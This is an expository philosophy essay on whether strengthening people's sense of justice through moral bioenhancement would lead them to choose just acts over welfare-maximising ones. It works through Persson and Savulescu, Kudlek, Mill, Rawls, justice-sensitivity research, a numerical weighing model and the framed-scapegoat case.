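# Does strengthening the sense of justice lead people to choose just acts over acts that maximise welfare?

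## The proposal to strengthen the sense of justice, and the utilitarian worry about it

Moral bioenhancement means improving people's moral motives or judgement by drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. It is one kind of biomedical enhancement, which healthy people use to become better at something. For example, some musicians take beta-blockers to calm their nerves before performing, and some students take methylphenidate (Ritalin) to do better in examinations. Since about 2008 philosophers have argued over whether similar means could, and should, make people morally better. Much of that argument concerns freedom and safety, but a narrower dispute concerns justice. Some advocates want to strengthen people's sense of justice. A critic defending utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, can reply that juster people may do less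 good.

People can disagree about what "morally better" means. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defined moral enhancement by motives, so that a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to leave her with better motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. Douglas's examples are modest. They involve weakening an emotion, such as aversion to a racial group or an impulse to violence, that interferes with good motives on almost any moral theory.

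### Motives for small groups

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who have defended moral bioenhancement in a book and a dozen or so papers, are more ambitious, because they want to strengthen good motives as well as weaken bad ones. In support, Persson and Savulescu (2017) point out in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* that for most of our species' 150,000 years, people lived in small, close-knit societies whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Evolution in those conditions probably left people caring most about themselves, their kin and friends, and the near future. People with much the same motives can now alter the climate and build nuclear weapons.

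Persson and Savulescu worry most about the power to harm. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that harming is in general easier than benefiting. Any driver in a city could kill several people on an ordinary day by steering into a crowd, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save that many. Keeping someone alive requires countless conditions, and removing one of them is enough to kill. Better technology increases the harm people can do. Their example in the 2017 paper is an Australian experiment in which scientists inadvertently produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every mouse, and published the work on the internet. They fear that terrorists with that knowledge could engineer a smallpox virus that kills nearly everyone it infects, whereas natural smallpox kills about 30%. They call the worst case "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on the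 planet impossible for ever.

Other dangers don't require malice. On Persson and Savulescu's account, climate change and world poverty persist because people feel little for distant strangers, discount the future, respond to a thousand sufferers about as strongly as to one, and feel barely responsible for what they merely let happen. Governments have had proposals on both problems for decades, but in a democracy voters have to support them. In *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu attribute the lack of progress to too few people in rich countries, and in countries becoming rich, being willing to make sacrifices for others.

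Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book *Unfit for the Future*, argue against relying on education, because some 2,500 years of moral teaching have improved conduct far less than science has improved technology over the same period. Moral doctrines have got better (few people now defend racism openly), but each generation has to learn again to live by them, and people can fall back into brutality very fast when political conditions allow it. Greater intelligence would not close the gap either, because a clever and purely selfish person could see good reason to rob an injured stranger in the wilderness.

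Biomedical means could help only if moral motives have some biological basis. The chapter offers two pieces of evidence that the sense of justice has one. Björn Wallace and associates had twins play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Identical twins closely resembled each other in what they offered and what they would accept, but fraternal twins did not. The primatologist Frans de Waal found that capuchin monkeys often refused to trade a token for cucumber when a partner got a grape for the same task, and refused more often still when the partner got the grape without doing the task. De Waal adds that the monkeys objected only when they themselves were treated worse, and Persson and Savulescu concede that this may fall short of a full sense of fairness.

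None of this amounts to a treatment. Persson and Savulescu call their proposal cautious. They acknowledge that research is in its infancy, that researchers may never find safe and effective methods, and that biomedical methods would work alongside moral education and better laws. They claim that the danger is great enough to justify looking for them.

### Why altruism is not enough

The two motives they want to strengthen are altruism and a sense of justice. By altruism they mean wanting things to go well for others for the others' own sake. People naturally feel this more strongly towards family, friends and those they can see suffering, and strengthening the motive may leave it just as partial. In experiments, people given the hormone oxytocin, which promotes trust and generosity, became more willing to sacrifice a person of another race to save a group than to sacrifice a person of their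 own race.

Reflection can correct the partiality. Someone who sees no good reason to favour one group over another may come to want things to go as well as possible for as many as possible, which is roughly the utilitarian goal. Persson and Savulescu find a fault in that goal too, because the total can be highest when some people do much better than others. For example, one policy might give each of ten people 10 units of well-being, a total of 100, while another gives one person 92 and the other nine 1 each, a total of 101. A perfectly impartial altruist would favour the second policy, which many people would call unfair.

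So Persson and Savulescu add the sense of justice, which they describe as a desire to do what one thinks just or fair. Some philosophers hold that justice consists in people getting what they deserve, others in people having what they have a right to, and others in equality. Persson and Savulescu deliberately leave this question open when they recommend strengthening the desire. They say that moral reasoning has to settle it, and that enhancement of moral motives would need the help of such reasoning.

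They think people's common-sense idea of justice is already "firmly wedded to deserts and rights". They trace desert to tit-for-tat, the strategy of returning favours for favours and injuries for injuries, and rights to the special ferocity with which animals defend their bodies, territory and food. In common sense, equality only fills the gaps that desert and rights leave. They admit that a theory giving equality a larger place would revise common sense extensively.

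### Utilitarianism and its relatives

Utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, ranks the available acts by the total well-being they produce, counting each person's well-being equally. The utility-maximising act is the one that ranks highest. The oldest version of utilitarianism, hedonism, equates well-being with pleasure minus pain, but the dispute over justice does not depend on that definition.

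The theory conflicts with ordinary moral opinion in two ways. It contains no constraints, which are moral bars on treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would produce greater total well-being. It is also very demanding, because the well-being of every sentient being counts, including strangers and animals.

Utilitarians disagree about what to judge by its effect on total well-being. Direct utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if it maximises total well-being. Indirect utilitarians judge an act by the rules or dispositions it comes from, and choose those rules and dispositions for their effect on total well-being. If a lie would make a friend feel better and do no harm, a direct utilitarian has to tell it, but an indirect utilitarian may refuse, reasoning that a rule against lying does more good over time than case-by-case judgement.

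Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, which *On Consequentialism and Fairness* defines as the view that only the outcomes of actions have moral relevance. This definition leaves open what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians hold that only well-being does, but other consequentialists add further goods. They might hold that an equal distribution is better in itself, or that pleasure is worth more when the person who enjoys it deserves it. For such consequentialists, the just act can be the best act even though it yields less welfare. In the example of the ten people, the policy with the smaller total could be the better one.

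Persson and Savulescu are consequentialists of this broader sort. They describe their theory as having two levels. The ground level contains the true principles, which in their case concern both universal beneficence and justice. The level above contains common-sense principles that are strictly false, but that people do well to live by because the results are better. Since justice appears at the ground level, they can accept some loss of total welfare for its sake, which a utilitarian cannot do, at least at that level.

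### Kudlek's argument

The philosopher Karolina Kudlek examines the proposal from the utilitarian's side in *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* (2021). Kudlek begins with the case in favour. If enhancement widened people's concern and helped to avert catastrophe, and if leaving things alone, moral education and cognitive enhancement all promised less, utilitarians would have to regard it as required, even if it somewhat reduced the freedom of the people who underwent it. Kudlek then raises three worries. Strengthening common-sense motives might favour gut reaction over calculation, stronger altruism might stay partial, and a stronger sense of justice might lead people to choose the just act over the one that maximises utility.

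Persson and Savulescu brought in justice partly to make up for what altruism lacks, so the worry about justice touches the remedy itself. Kudlek does not number the steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Strengthening a person's sense of justice strengthens the desire to do what that person thinks just.
2. Most people's idea of justice rests on rights and desert.
3. The acts that rights and desert favour sometimes produce less welfare than another available act.
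4. So people with a strengthened sense of justice will more often choose the just act over the utility-maximising one.

Kudlek takes premise 1 from Persson and Savulescu's account of the sense of justice. Premise 2 comes from their remarks on desert, rights and tit-for-tat. Independent support for premise 2 is more general. *Sidetracked by trolleys*, a paper about how psychologists interpret moral dilemmas, describes common-sense morality as plainly not utilitarian and as made up of many fairly specific rules and considerations. That fits premise 2 but does not show that rights and desert predominate.

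Kudlek illustrates premise 3 with the sacrifice of one innocent person for the sake of many. People often find such a sacrifice hard to accept even when it would maximise utility. Someone who already has a strong intuition that it is unfair would resist it more firmly if their sense of justice were strengthened. Kudlek expects that person to become less likely to reach the utilitarian judgement and less likely to act on it. Persson and Savulescu would not defend every intuition of this kind. They reject the doctrine that harming is harder to justify than failing to benefit, and they say that even people convinced it is false, themselves included, find the feeling behind it hard to shake off.

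Some utilitarians would reject premise 3 because they define "just" as "utility-maximising", which makes just acts and utility-maximising acts the same. Kudlek sets this conception aside because most people do not think of justice that way, and enhancement would work on the ideas people actually have.

Kudlek allows that the just act and the utility-maximising act will sometimes coincide, but calls this "merely a matter of chance", since a desire for justice is not a desire to maximise utility. Kudlek thinks strengthening altruism at the same time would not help, because a person with two stronger desires may only feel a sharper conflict between them. Technology that fine-tuned people's deliberation as well as their motives might avoid the problem, if it could be built. Kudlek concludes that direct utilitarians are unlikely to support moral bioenhancement, though indirect utilitarians may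 have good reason to.

The conclusion also relies on the assumption that a stronger desire for justice would override a wish to do the most good, and so lower welfare in the way Kudlek describes. The desire might instead override greed or a parent's favouritism.

The kinds of justice bear on the premises differently. A right not to be harmed for other people's benefit matters in cases where violating it would do more good, so it supports premise 3 most clearly, and the philosophical question is whether anything justifies the right. Competing claims arise when someone can help one person or several others but not everyone. Premise 3 is less secure in these cases, because many people think that fairness itself favours the larger group, while others think that the one person should have an equal chance. Equal shares cast doubt on premise 2, because they are neither a right nor a reward in the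 common-sense scheme Persson and Savulescu describe. They also cast doubt on premise 3, because an equal division can lower or raise total welfare.

Desert bears on premise 3 mainly through punishment. Douglas remarked in 2008 that a concern for justice may lead someone to inflict a fitting punishment on a wrongdoer. The punishment hurts the wrongdoer but may deter others, so whether it lowers welfare on balance depends on the case. Impartiality is the kind of justice that fits Kudlek's argument worst. Mill counted it among the obligations of justice, and if people's idea of justice includes giving everyone's interests equal weight, premise 2 leaves out the part of that idea that favours the utility-maximising act. Premise 1 raises a different difficulty, which no theory of justice can settle. A drug that changes how people treat others may have strengthened their desire to do what they think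 just, or it may have changed some other motive that produces similar behaviour.

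## What it means to strengthen a sense of justice

Whether a drug has strengthened someone's sense of justice depends on what a sense of justice is, and philosophers disagree about that. Mill thought it was resentment, widened by sympathy to cover wrongs to anyone. John Rawls described it as a settled attachment to fair principles. Persson and Savulescu mean only the desire to do what one thinks just, whatever that is. An intervention might strengthen the motive in one of these senses and not in the others, and whether welfare rises or falls might depend on which one it strengthens.

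### Resentment, attachment and bare desire

Mill's account is in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where he answers the objection that justice and utility are different in kind. The feeling of justice, Mill argues, contains a desire to punish someone who has done harm and a belief that some definite person has suffered by it. The desire to punish comes from self-defence and sympathy. Every animal tries to hurt whatever hurts it or its young. Human beings do the same, but they can sympathise with all other people, and even with all sentient creatures, and they are clever enough to see that an attack on their society endangers them as well. So they come to resent injuries to strangers. (Persson and Savulescu's story about desert and tit-for-tat begins in much the same place.)

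Mill thinks this resentment becomes moral when a person feels it only where the good of society calls for it. Such a person resents a wrong that harms society even if it does not otherwise harm him, and does not resent an injury to himself, however painful, unless society has an interest in preventing injuries of that kind. He need not be thinking of society at the time, as long as he feels he is asserting a rule that benefits others as well as himself.

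On this account, strengthening the sense of justice could mean strengthening resentment or sympathy. Strengthening resentment alone would make people vindictive, while strengthening sympathy and its control over resentment would make them more just. This should also do good on the whole, because Mill holds that the moralised feeling works only in directions that agree with the general good. A utilitarian of Mill's kind could still do less good in a single case by keeping to a beneficial rule than by breaking it, and Kudlek's worry would apply only to such cases.

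Rawls (1963), in *The Sense of Justice*, took up Rousseau's claim that the sense of justice is a true sentiment of the heart that grows out of people's earliest affections, and constructed a psychology in which the claim might hold. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, describes this growth in stages. Small children come to love parents who plainly love them. Older children join schools, teams and groups of friends, come to like and trust the members who do their part under rules that everyone knows to be fair, and want to be good sports themselves. People who see that fair institutions have benefited them and those they care about then come to want to be just and to uphold the principles behind those institutions, even towards fellow citizens for whom they have no particular feeling.

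Rawls thinks the right principles are the ones people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. But his account of moral growth leaves room for a utilitarian to have a sense of justice too. He allows that the last stage may get its content from any of the traditional moral doctrines, and at one point he speaks of a sense of justice "as defined by the principle of utility".

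Rawls also separates the sense of justice from motives that resemble it. An egoist may act as a just person would, but for other reasons. Someone with no sense of justice can be furious at unfair treatment but not indignant, because indignation requires accepting a principle that the other person has broken. Rawls admits that anger and resentment may look the same over a short stretch of conduct. Researchers who observe people for only an afternoon could therefore easily mistake a drug that makes people angrier at unfair offers for one that strengthens their sense of justice.

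Persson and Savulescu's definition is thinner than either of these, but it has some conditions. The enhancement must make people more willing to try to do what they think is right, so swimming lessons do not count, even if they make it easier to save someone from drowning. People must also want to do the right thing for its own sake, so fines and prison sentences do not make anyone morally better. Reducing greed, envy or sloth might help people act justly, but Persson and Savulescu would call that moral bioenhancement only in a wider sense, because it does not change a person's concern for others.

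This thin account is open to an objection that Rawls made to the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross thought the highest moral motive was the desire to do what is right simply because it is right. Rawls replied that a desire with no further description lacks any apparent reason and "resembles a preference for tea rather than coffee". Persson and Savulescu can answer that moral reasoning, which has to accompany the enhancement, supplies the reasons.

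Even so, it matters which desire a drug acts on. Someone who wants to do whatever is just will act differently after changing their mind about justice, but someone who wants wrongdoers to suffer, and thinks of that as justice, may still want this after an argument persuades them that it is wrong. A drug may not be able to strengthen the general desire to be just without also strengthening particular desires like this one.

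### Noticing, believing and wanting

Suppose that a woman earns more than a colleague who does the same job. She may not notice, she may think it fair because he joined the firm later, or she may think it unfair but do nothing because speaking up might cost her a raise. To get her to speak up, someone would have to draw her attention to the difference, change her mind about whether it is fair, or strengthen her desire to act on her belief that it is unfair. Persson and Savulescu propose to strengthen the desire.

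Persson and Savulescu argue that evolution puts no significant limits on what people can come to believe about morality, but that it helps explain why their motives usually lag behind their beliefs. Rich democracies officially hold that all human beings have equal worth, yet only a few of them give the 0.7% of GDP that the United Nations set as a target decades ago. The European Union's treaty requires member states to pay full regard to the welfare of animals, yet the Union's farmers breed and kill billions of animals for food. These examples don't clearly show that motives lag behind beliefs. Some people who sincerely believe in equal worth may not believe that it obliges them to give foreign aid, and a stronger desire to do what they think just would not make them give any.

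Mill says that even in one person's mind, justice consists of many rules, which do not always agree. In his example, the members of a co-operative must decide whether more skilful workers should earn more. One side argues that everyone who does their best deserves equally well, and that talented people already have enough advantages. The other argues that skilful workers produce more, so refusing them a larger share is a kind of robbery. Mill thinks that appeals to justice cannot settle the dispute, and that only social utility can. Strengthening a member's desire for justice would make them care more about the outcome without helping them know which outcome to want.

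Mill adds that people's ideas of equality follow their ideas of what is useful. Those who think society needs distinctions of rank see nothing unjust in unequal wealth, while those who think such inequality is harmful also think it unjust. If he is right, new evidence about the effects of inequality could change what a person thinks is just without changing how strongly they desire justice.

The difference between beliefs and desires matters most for a convinced direct utilitarian, who thinks the just act is the one that maximises well-being. Suppose she believes that she should give away much of her salary but usually doesn't. If a drug strengthens her desire to do what she thinks is just, without changing her beliefs, she will give away more and so maximise welfare more often. Premise 1 of Kudlek's argument describes only this strengthening of desire, which in her case doesn't conflict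 with utilitarianism. The conflict arises only with premise 2, that most people's idea of justice rests on rights and desert.

Kudlek can fairly reply that few people, and not even all direct utilitarians, think of justice as this woman does. Some direct utilitarians would say that an unjust act can be right, so a stronger desire for justice would pull them away from what they think right. A drug might also strengthen an old feeling instead of the desire to act on one's beliefs. If it strengthened the special reluctance to harm that Persson and Savulescu still feel but no longer endorse, they would act less like utilitarians even though their beliefs had not changed.

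Kudlek's prediction covers judgement as well as action, but if the sense of justice is a desire, only the part about action follows directly. A stronger desire could still affect judgement indirectly. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* (Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues, 2022) mentions research in which people condemned restrictions on speech they agreed with more strongly than the same restrictions on speech they opposed, while denying that the content of the speech should matter. This is evidence that wishes can bias judgements about justice, but those wishes were partisan, and a desire for justice may not have the same effect.

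### Justice sensitivity

Psychologists have questionnaires that bear on some of these distinctions. Schmitt and colleagues, who proposed the idea of justice sensitivity, listed four signs of it: how often people notice injustice, how strongly they react to it, how persistently they brood on it and how much they want to put it right. Schmitt's group found that anger and brooding were the better indicators, so they built the later scales around emotional reactions and intrusive thoughts, as Groskurth, Beierlein and colleagues (2023) recount. A high score therefore shows that injustice upsets someone, but it does not directly show what they will do about it. It also does not show what they think justice requires, since scores are fairly independent of people's attitudes to principles of distribution.

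The scales measure sensitivity to injustice in four roles. Victim sensitivity is anger at injustice to oneself, and people high in it tend to want retaliation. One item measuring it is "It makes me angry when others are undeservingly better off than me". Observer sensitivity is indignation at injustice that one witnesses. Beneficiary sensitivity is guilt about gaining passively from an injustice to someone else, and perpetrator sensitivity is guilt about committing one.

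How people behave depends a lot on the role in which they are sensitive to injustice. In studies that Groskurth and colleagues review, people with high victim sensitivity were more willing to exploit others in experimental games, cooperated less and were less generous in general. Baumert and colleagues found in samples from the Philippines, Germany and Australia that victim-sensitive people were more reluctant to cooperate when others might exploit them. People high in observer, beneficiary or perpetrator sensitivity cooperated more in situations that tempted them not to. *Justice Sensitivity in Middle Childhood* describes victim sensitivity as an egoistic interest in justice, and observer and perpetrator sensitivity as an altruistic one.

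Part of the explanation may be that justice-sensitive people watch for signs of injustice and tend to interpret even ambiguous situations as unjust, as *Responses Toward Injustice Shaped by Justice Sensitivity* describes. Someone who expects others to cheat has a reason not to trust them. *How Victim Sensitivity leads to Uncooperative Behavior via Expectancies of Injustice* reports two studies of this idea. In the first, the researchers exposed some participants to unfair behaviour by a supposed partner and others to a fair outcome. Everyone then read stories with ambiguous endings and rated how well just and unjust endings fitted them. Next they played a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to hand to another, who may or may not return a share. The researchers predicted that the unfair experience would lead victim-sensitive people to expect injustice in the stories and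 then to hold back in the game. The paper, as its title indicates, attributes their uncooperative behaviour to this expectation. Such people may believe that they are only refusing to let others cheat them.

Eftedal and colleagues think two traits underlie the four scales. All four kinds of sensitivity tend to go together, which suggests a general concern for justice. But earlier studies had found that victim sensitivity correlates less strongly with beneficiary and perpetrator sensitivity, which a single trait does not explain well. Eftedal and colleagues gave a short version of the questionnaire to 610 pairs of Norwegian twins, with an average age of 65, and found evidence for a "principled" trait that raises all four scores and an "opportunistic" one that raises victim sensitivity and makes people less likely to see themselves as perpetrators.

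By comparing identical with fraternal twins, they estimated that genetic differences account for 45% of the variation in the principled trait and 69% in the opportunistic one. This fits Persson and Savulescu's claim that the sense of justice has a biological basis, but the self-serving part looks more heritable than the principled part, which is awkward for them. The word "opportunistic" is also an interpretation. Some people may score high on victim sensitivity because others have treated them badly, and Groskurth and colleagues note that this sensitivity is slightly higher among people with lower incomes.

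Persson and Savulescu's definition concerns a person's own conduct, so perpetrator sensitivity comes closest to what they want to strengthen. Victim sensitivity is more like Mill's resentment before sympathy has widened it. The difference probably matters for welfare, because in a social dilemma each player gains by holding back but contributing raises the group's total. A drug that raised perpetrator sensitivity might raise welfare, and one that raised victim sensitivity might lower it. This is only a guess from correlations, since the researchers measured people's sensitivity and did not change it. The games also set justice against self-interest, whereas Kudlek worries that people will choose justice over greater total welfare.

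### A weighing model

A small model makes it easier to compare those two conflicts. Suppose that a person gives each available act a score and chooses the act with the highest one:

score = (weight on self × own gain) + (weight on welfare × total welfare) + (weight on justice × justice)

Own gain is what the person gets out of the act. Total welfare is the change in everyone's well-being, including the person's own. The justice number measures how just the person thinks the act is, with negative numbers for unjust acts. This number represents the person's belief about justice, and its weight represents their desire to act on that belief. Someone who fails to notice an injustice in effect uses zero instead of a negative number. The starting weights are 1 for own gain and 0.5 each for total welfare and justice. All the numbers are invented.

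Suppose people score an act by adding their own gain, half the change in total welfare, and half their rating of the act's justice, which is negative if they think it unjust. Someone finds a wallet. Keeping it would bring the finder 10 and cost the owner 15, counting the trouble of replacing the cards, so total welfare would fall by 5. The finder thinks keeping it is plainly unjust and rates its justice at −10. Keeping the wallet scores 10 − 2.5 − 5 = 2.5 and returning it scores 0, so the finder keeps it. In another case, a man can harm one person to help several. He gains nothing himself, total welfare rises by 8, and he rates the justice of the act at −6. Doing the harm scores 4 − 3 = 1 and refraining scores 0, so he does the harm.

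| Act | Own gain | Total welfare | Justice | Score at the start | Score with justice weight doubled | Score with welfare and justice weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the wallet | 10 | −5 | −10 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Harming one to help several | 0 | 8 | −6 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

If a drug doubles the weight on justice alone, both scores fall below zero and both people decide against the act. The finder returns the wallet, and welfare is 5 higher than it would have been. The man refrains from the harm, and welfare is 8 lower. Here, a stronger sense of justice raises welfare when it outweighs greed and lowers it when it outweighs a wish to help the larger number. Whether it would do good on balance depends on how often each kind of case arises.

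The size of the change matters too. With these numbers, the weight on justice has to rise above about 0.67 to stop the harm and above 0.75 for the wallet to be returned. A mild drug that raised it to 0.7 would reduce welfare by 8 units in the first case and change nothing in the second. Different numbers could reverse the order of these thresholds, and then a mild drug would do only good.

A convinced utilitarian gives each act a justice number equal to its total welfare, so adding weight to justice adds weight to welfare. If the extra weight makes her switch to another act, that act must have greater total welfare, because nothing else in the score has changed. If anyone else switches because of the extra weight, it follows only that they think the new act is more just.

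The same two cases can test Kudlek's doubt that it would help to strengthen altruism too. The last column of the table shows the results when the weights on welfare and justice both double. The finder returns the wallet, and the man still does the harm. Welfare is 5 higher in the first case and no lower in the second. Kudlek is probably right about the man's feelings. His pull towards helping has grown from 4 to 8 and his reluctance to harm from 3 to 6, so he may well agonise more. But his choice depends on the ratio of the two weights, which has not changed. He does the harm as long as the weight on justice is less than four-thirds of the weight on welfare.

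In the model, doubling the weights on welfare and justice leads to the same choices as halving the weight on self. Persson and Savulescu would count only the doubling as moral bioenhancement in the narrow sense. A drug that reduced greed would still lead to the same choices.

Kudlek could reply that people who feel torn often put off deciding, and someone who puts off deciding whether to harm one person to help several has in practice refrained. If stronger feelings on both sides made this more common, welfare would suffer even if the ratio between the two motives stayed the same. A real treatment is also unlikely to strengthen both motives by exactly the same factor, and a drug that strengthened the sense of justice more than altruism would bring back some of the welfare loss.

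### Motives that work as vetoes

The model leaves out love of particular people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who doubts that strengthening a good motive reliably makes people act better, gives the example of a parent who neglects a child out of excessive concern for duties of justice towards strangers (*Egalitarianism and moral bioenhancement*, 2014). Here a stronger sense of justice has displaced parental love, which is neither greed nor impartial benevolence. The strangers may gain more than the child loses, or they may gain very little while the child loses a great deal.

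A more serious omission is that some motives do not work as weights. In the model, a person will commit any injustice if it does enough good or benefits them enough. But many people rule out killing an innocent person before weighing the consequences, and philosophers who believe in constraints think they are right to do so. Rawls thinks the sense of justice works like this in general. A person cannot satisfy it by treating it as one desire among others, because it is a desire to put justice first. Rawls writes that a just person "is not prepared to do certain things", and that someone who gives in to temptation too easily was prepared to do them after all.

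Mill suggests how a weight could come to feel like a veto. He argues that people depend on security for everything else they value, so their feelings about it become far more intense than their feelings about ordinary benefits, until the difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. The claim to security then seems infinite and impossible to compare with anything else. On this view the apparent veto is a very large weight, which a large enough total of other benefits could in principle outweigh.

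If the veto is a real one, it has no weight to double, but a drug might make it hold up better under temptation or extend it to more acts. Suppose a woman already refuses to harm one person to help any number of others. Strengthening her sense of justice would not reduce welfare in that case, since she would refuse anyway, and it might still lead her to return wallets. Strengthening her altruism as well would not recover the 8 units, as it could for someone who weighs justice against welfare. Any new loss of welfare would come from her ruling out acts she used to allow. The loss would be small if she began refusing to tell a friend a comforting lie, but it could be very large if she began refusing to let doctors quarantine the carrier of a deadly disease.

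## Why it can be unjust to harm one person to help several

Most people would refuse to frame an innocent man for a crime, and many would refuse however much good it did. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey based an objection to utilitarianism on that refusal. In his example, the sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people, but only by framing and executing an innocent man. Framing the man would maximise welfare, but it would be unjust. Justice and welfare conflict so plainly here that the case is a good test of whether choosing justice over welfare is a mistake.

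### The sheriff's choice

Utilitarians can often avoid this conclusion by looking more closely at the facts. Someone may discover the fraud, and people who no longer trust the courts may do more damage than the rioters would have done. The sheriff also knows that an execution will kill the man, but only believes that the riot will happen. J. J. C. Smart (1973), himself a utilitarian, admits in *Utilitarianism For and Against* that such replies don't work in every case. McCloskey can add that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will ever find out, and can keep changing the details until the deaths are the only consequences left to compare. Indirect utilitarians don't clearly escape the problem either, because an unjust system of punishment might do more good than a just one. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, McCloskey (1965) concluded that whether a punishment is just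 is a more basic question than whether it is useful, and that we have to answer it first.

Sprigge (1965) replied for the utilitarians that McCloskey's examples are fanciful and therefore much less persuasive, and that a theory which never clashed with ordinary opinion could not criticise it. The rarity of such cases matters a great deal if the question is how much welfare would be lost by strengthening the sense of justice, because a refusal that almost never comes up makes almost no difference to total welfare. But McCloskey is asking what makes it wrong to frame the man. The utilitarian counts his death as one among hundreds and gives no weight to his innocence, so the reasons for sparing him are mostly about the riot, the courts and the chance of discovery.

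Smart accepts that a consistent utilitarian would have to frame the man. McCloskey had written that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew of who was happy to say so. Smart protests at the word "happy" and hopes the situation will never arise. He also thinks we would probably dislike and fear a sheriff who could do this, because anyone tough enough to kill an innocent man for the general good could do terrible things if selfish motives tempted him. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to live among people too squeamish to frame a scapegoat, and to be one of them. On this view, Smart could welcome a drug that made sheriffs more squeamish and still hold that a sheriff who took it and then refused to frame the man had acted wrongly.

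Smart remains a utilitarian partly because it is also hard to accept that the sheriff should refuse and let hundreds of people die in pain. Some philosophers would tell the sheriff to weigh the injustice against the deaths, but Smart doubts that anyone can. Smart feels pulled one way and then the other, and suspects that no moral theory will suit all our feelings.

### Separate persons

Rawls thought that utilitarians accept conclusions like Smart's because they reason about a society as if it were one person. His argument in *A Theory of Justice* goes roughly like this:

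1. It is rational for one person to accept a loss in return for a larger gain to himself, as when he goes to the dentist to avoid worse pain later.
2. Utilitarians apply the same rule to society, so that a loss to one person is worth accepting if others gain more.
3. The rule carries over only if different people are related to one another as the different stages of one life are.
4. They are not. The dentist's patient benefits from the pain he suffers, but the scapegoat gets nothing from the lives that his death saves.
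5. So the rule for one person gives no reason to sacrifice some people's interests to other people's.

Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

As it stands, the argument defeats only those utilitarians who start from the rule for one person. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that many arguments for utilitarianism don't start there. A utilitarian can begin with a general rule that larger gains outweigh smaller losses, whoever bears them. The trip to the dentist is then an instance of that rule involving only one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Rawls needs a stronger premise to block this move, namely that gains can make up for losses only within a single life.

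In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) argues that nobody can balance one person's life against others' for a greater social good, because no social entity exists to enjoy that good. There are only individual people, and a person who is used to benefit others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

Chappell and Meissner answer that everyone who needs help is also a separate person with only one life. Utilitarians who ask someone to bear a cost accept that he is distinct from the people who benefit. They deny only that this lets him veto every trade-off that goes against him. Almost everybody accepts some such trade-offs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Chappell and Meissner quote, note that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need accepts imposing a cost on one person to benefit another. The utilitarian R. M. Hare argued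 that having equal concern for all people simply means giving equal weight to their interests.

A subtler complaint is that utilitarians treat people as containers for well-being, so that losing one hardly matters if another holds as much. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. Saving either would produce the same total well-being, so she is as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree that this is a deep mistake, but think a utilitarian need not make it. An art lover may use one painting to smother a fire that would destroy five others, and still grieve for the painting. Likewise, a utilitarian can care about each person separately, be torn between the two victims, and regret the death of the one she doesn't save. *Separate people have independent value* turns Rawls's objection around,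 arguing that if each person matters separately, torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one, and only views that add up harms to different people capture this.

These answers rebut the charge that utilitarians don't care about individuals, but they don't meet the complaint the scapegoat would make. He can object that the sheriff has no right to kill him without thinking that his life matters more than the lives of the rioters' victims, or that nobody may ever ask him for a sacrifice. Equal concern for everyone's interests doesn't give the sheriff that right, but the separateness of persons doesn't show that he lacks it. Even if nobody's gain makes up for another's loss, it might follow only that people needn't sacrifice themselves for others. Showing that imposing the sacrifice wrongs the victim takes a further step, and according to the encyclopedia's entry, Nozick's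 material for that step is suggestive but not compelling.

### Constraints and goals

Someone who cares about rights might want as few violations of them as possible. Nozick calls this view a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but aims to minimise violations of rights instead of maximising happiness. It would not protect the scapegoat, because a mob that kills and burns violates the rights of everyone it attacks, and a sheriff who wanted to minimise violations would frame one innocent man to stop it.

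Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. The sheriff may try to save the neighbourhood by calling for reinforcements, moving people out or pleading with the crowd, but he may not frame the man. In the weighing model, a side constraint would rule out an act instead of being weighed against the act's benefits.

Nozick justifies side constraints with Kant's idea that people are ends and not merely means. A tool's owner may use it however he likes, except in ways that would harm other people. If nobody may ever use a thing in certain ways, then in those respects it isn't a tool. Side constraints forbid certain uses of people, and so mark the respects in which people are not tools. A rule to minimise the use of people as tools would not do this, because following it might require using one person to stop others from using five.

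Defenders of constraints disagree about which harms a constraint should rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024) divides deontological theories, which are those with constraints, into ones that focus on the person who acts and ones that focus on the victim. The first kind may forbid intending a death, or causing one as opposed to letting it happen. The second often forbids using someone's body, labour or talents without consent. All of these theories fit most people's judgments about two standard examples. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, and nearly everyone thinks he must not. In the other, a bystander can save five workers from a runaway trolley by turning it on to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think this is permissible, but Caviola and Greene report in *Moral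 Psychology and Utilitarianism* that most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body.

The theories have different implications in harsher cases. Suppose that everyone in a lifeboat will starve unless they kill and eat one of the group. Some views that focus on the agent permit the killing because it only hastens a death that was coming anyway. A theory that forbids using people prohibits it even so, and if the group complies, everybody dies. How much welfare is lost by respecting a constraint therefore depends on which constraint a person accepts, and two people with an equally strong sense of justice could behave very differently in the lifeboat.

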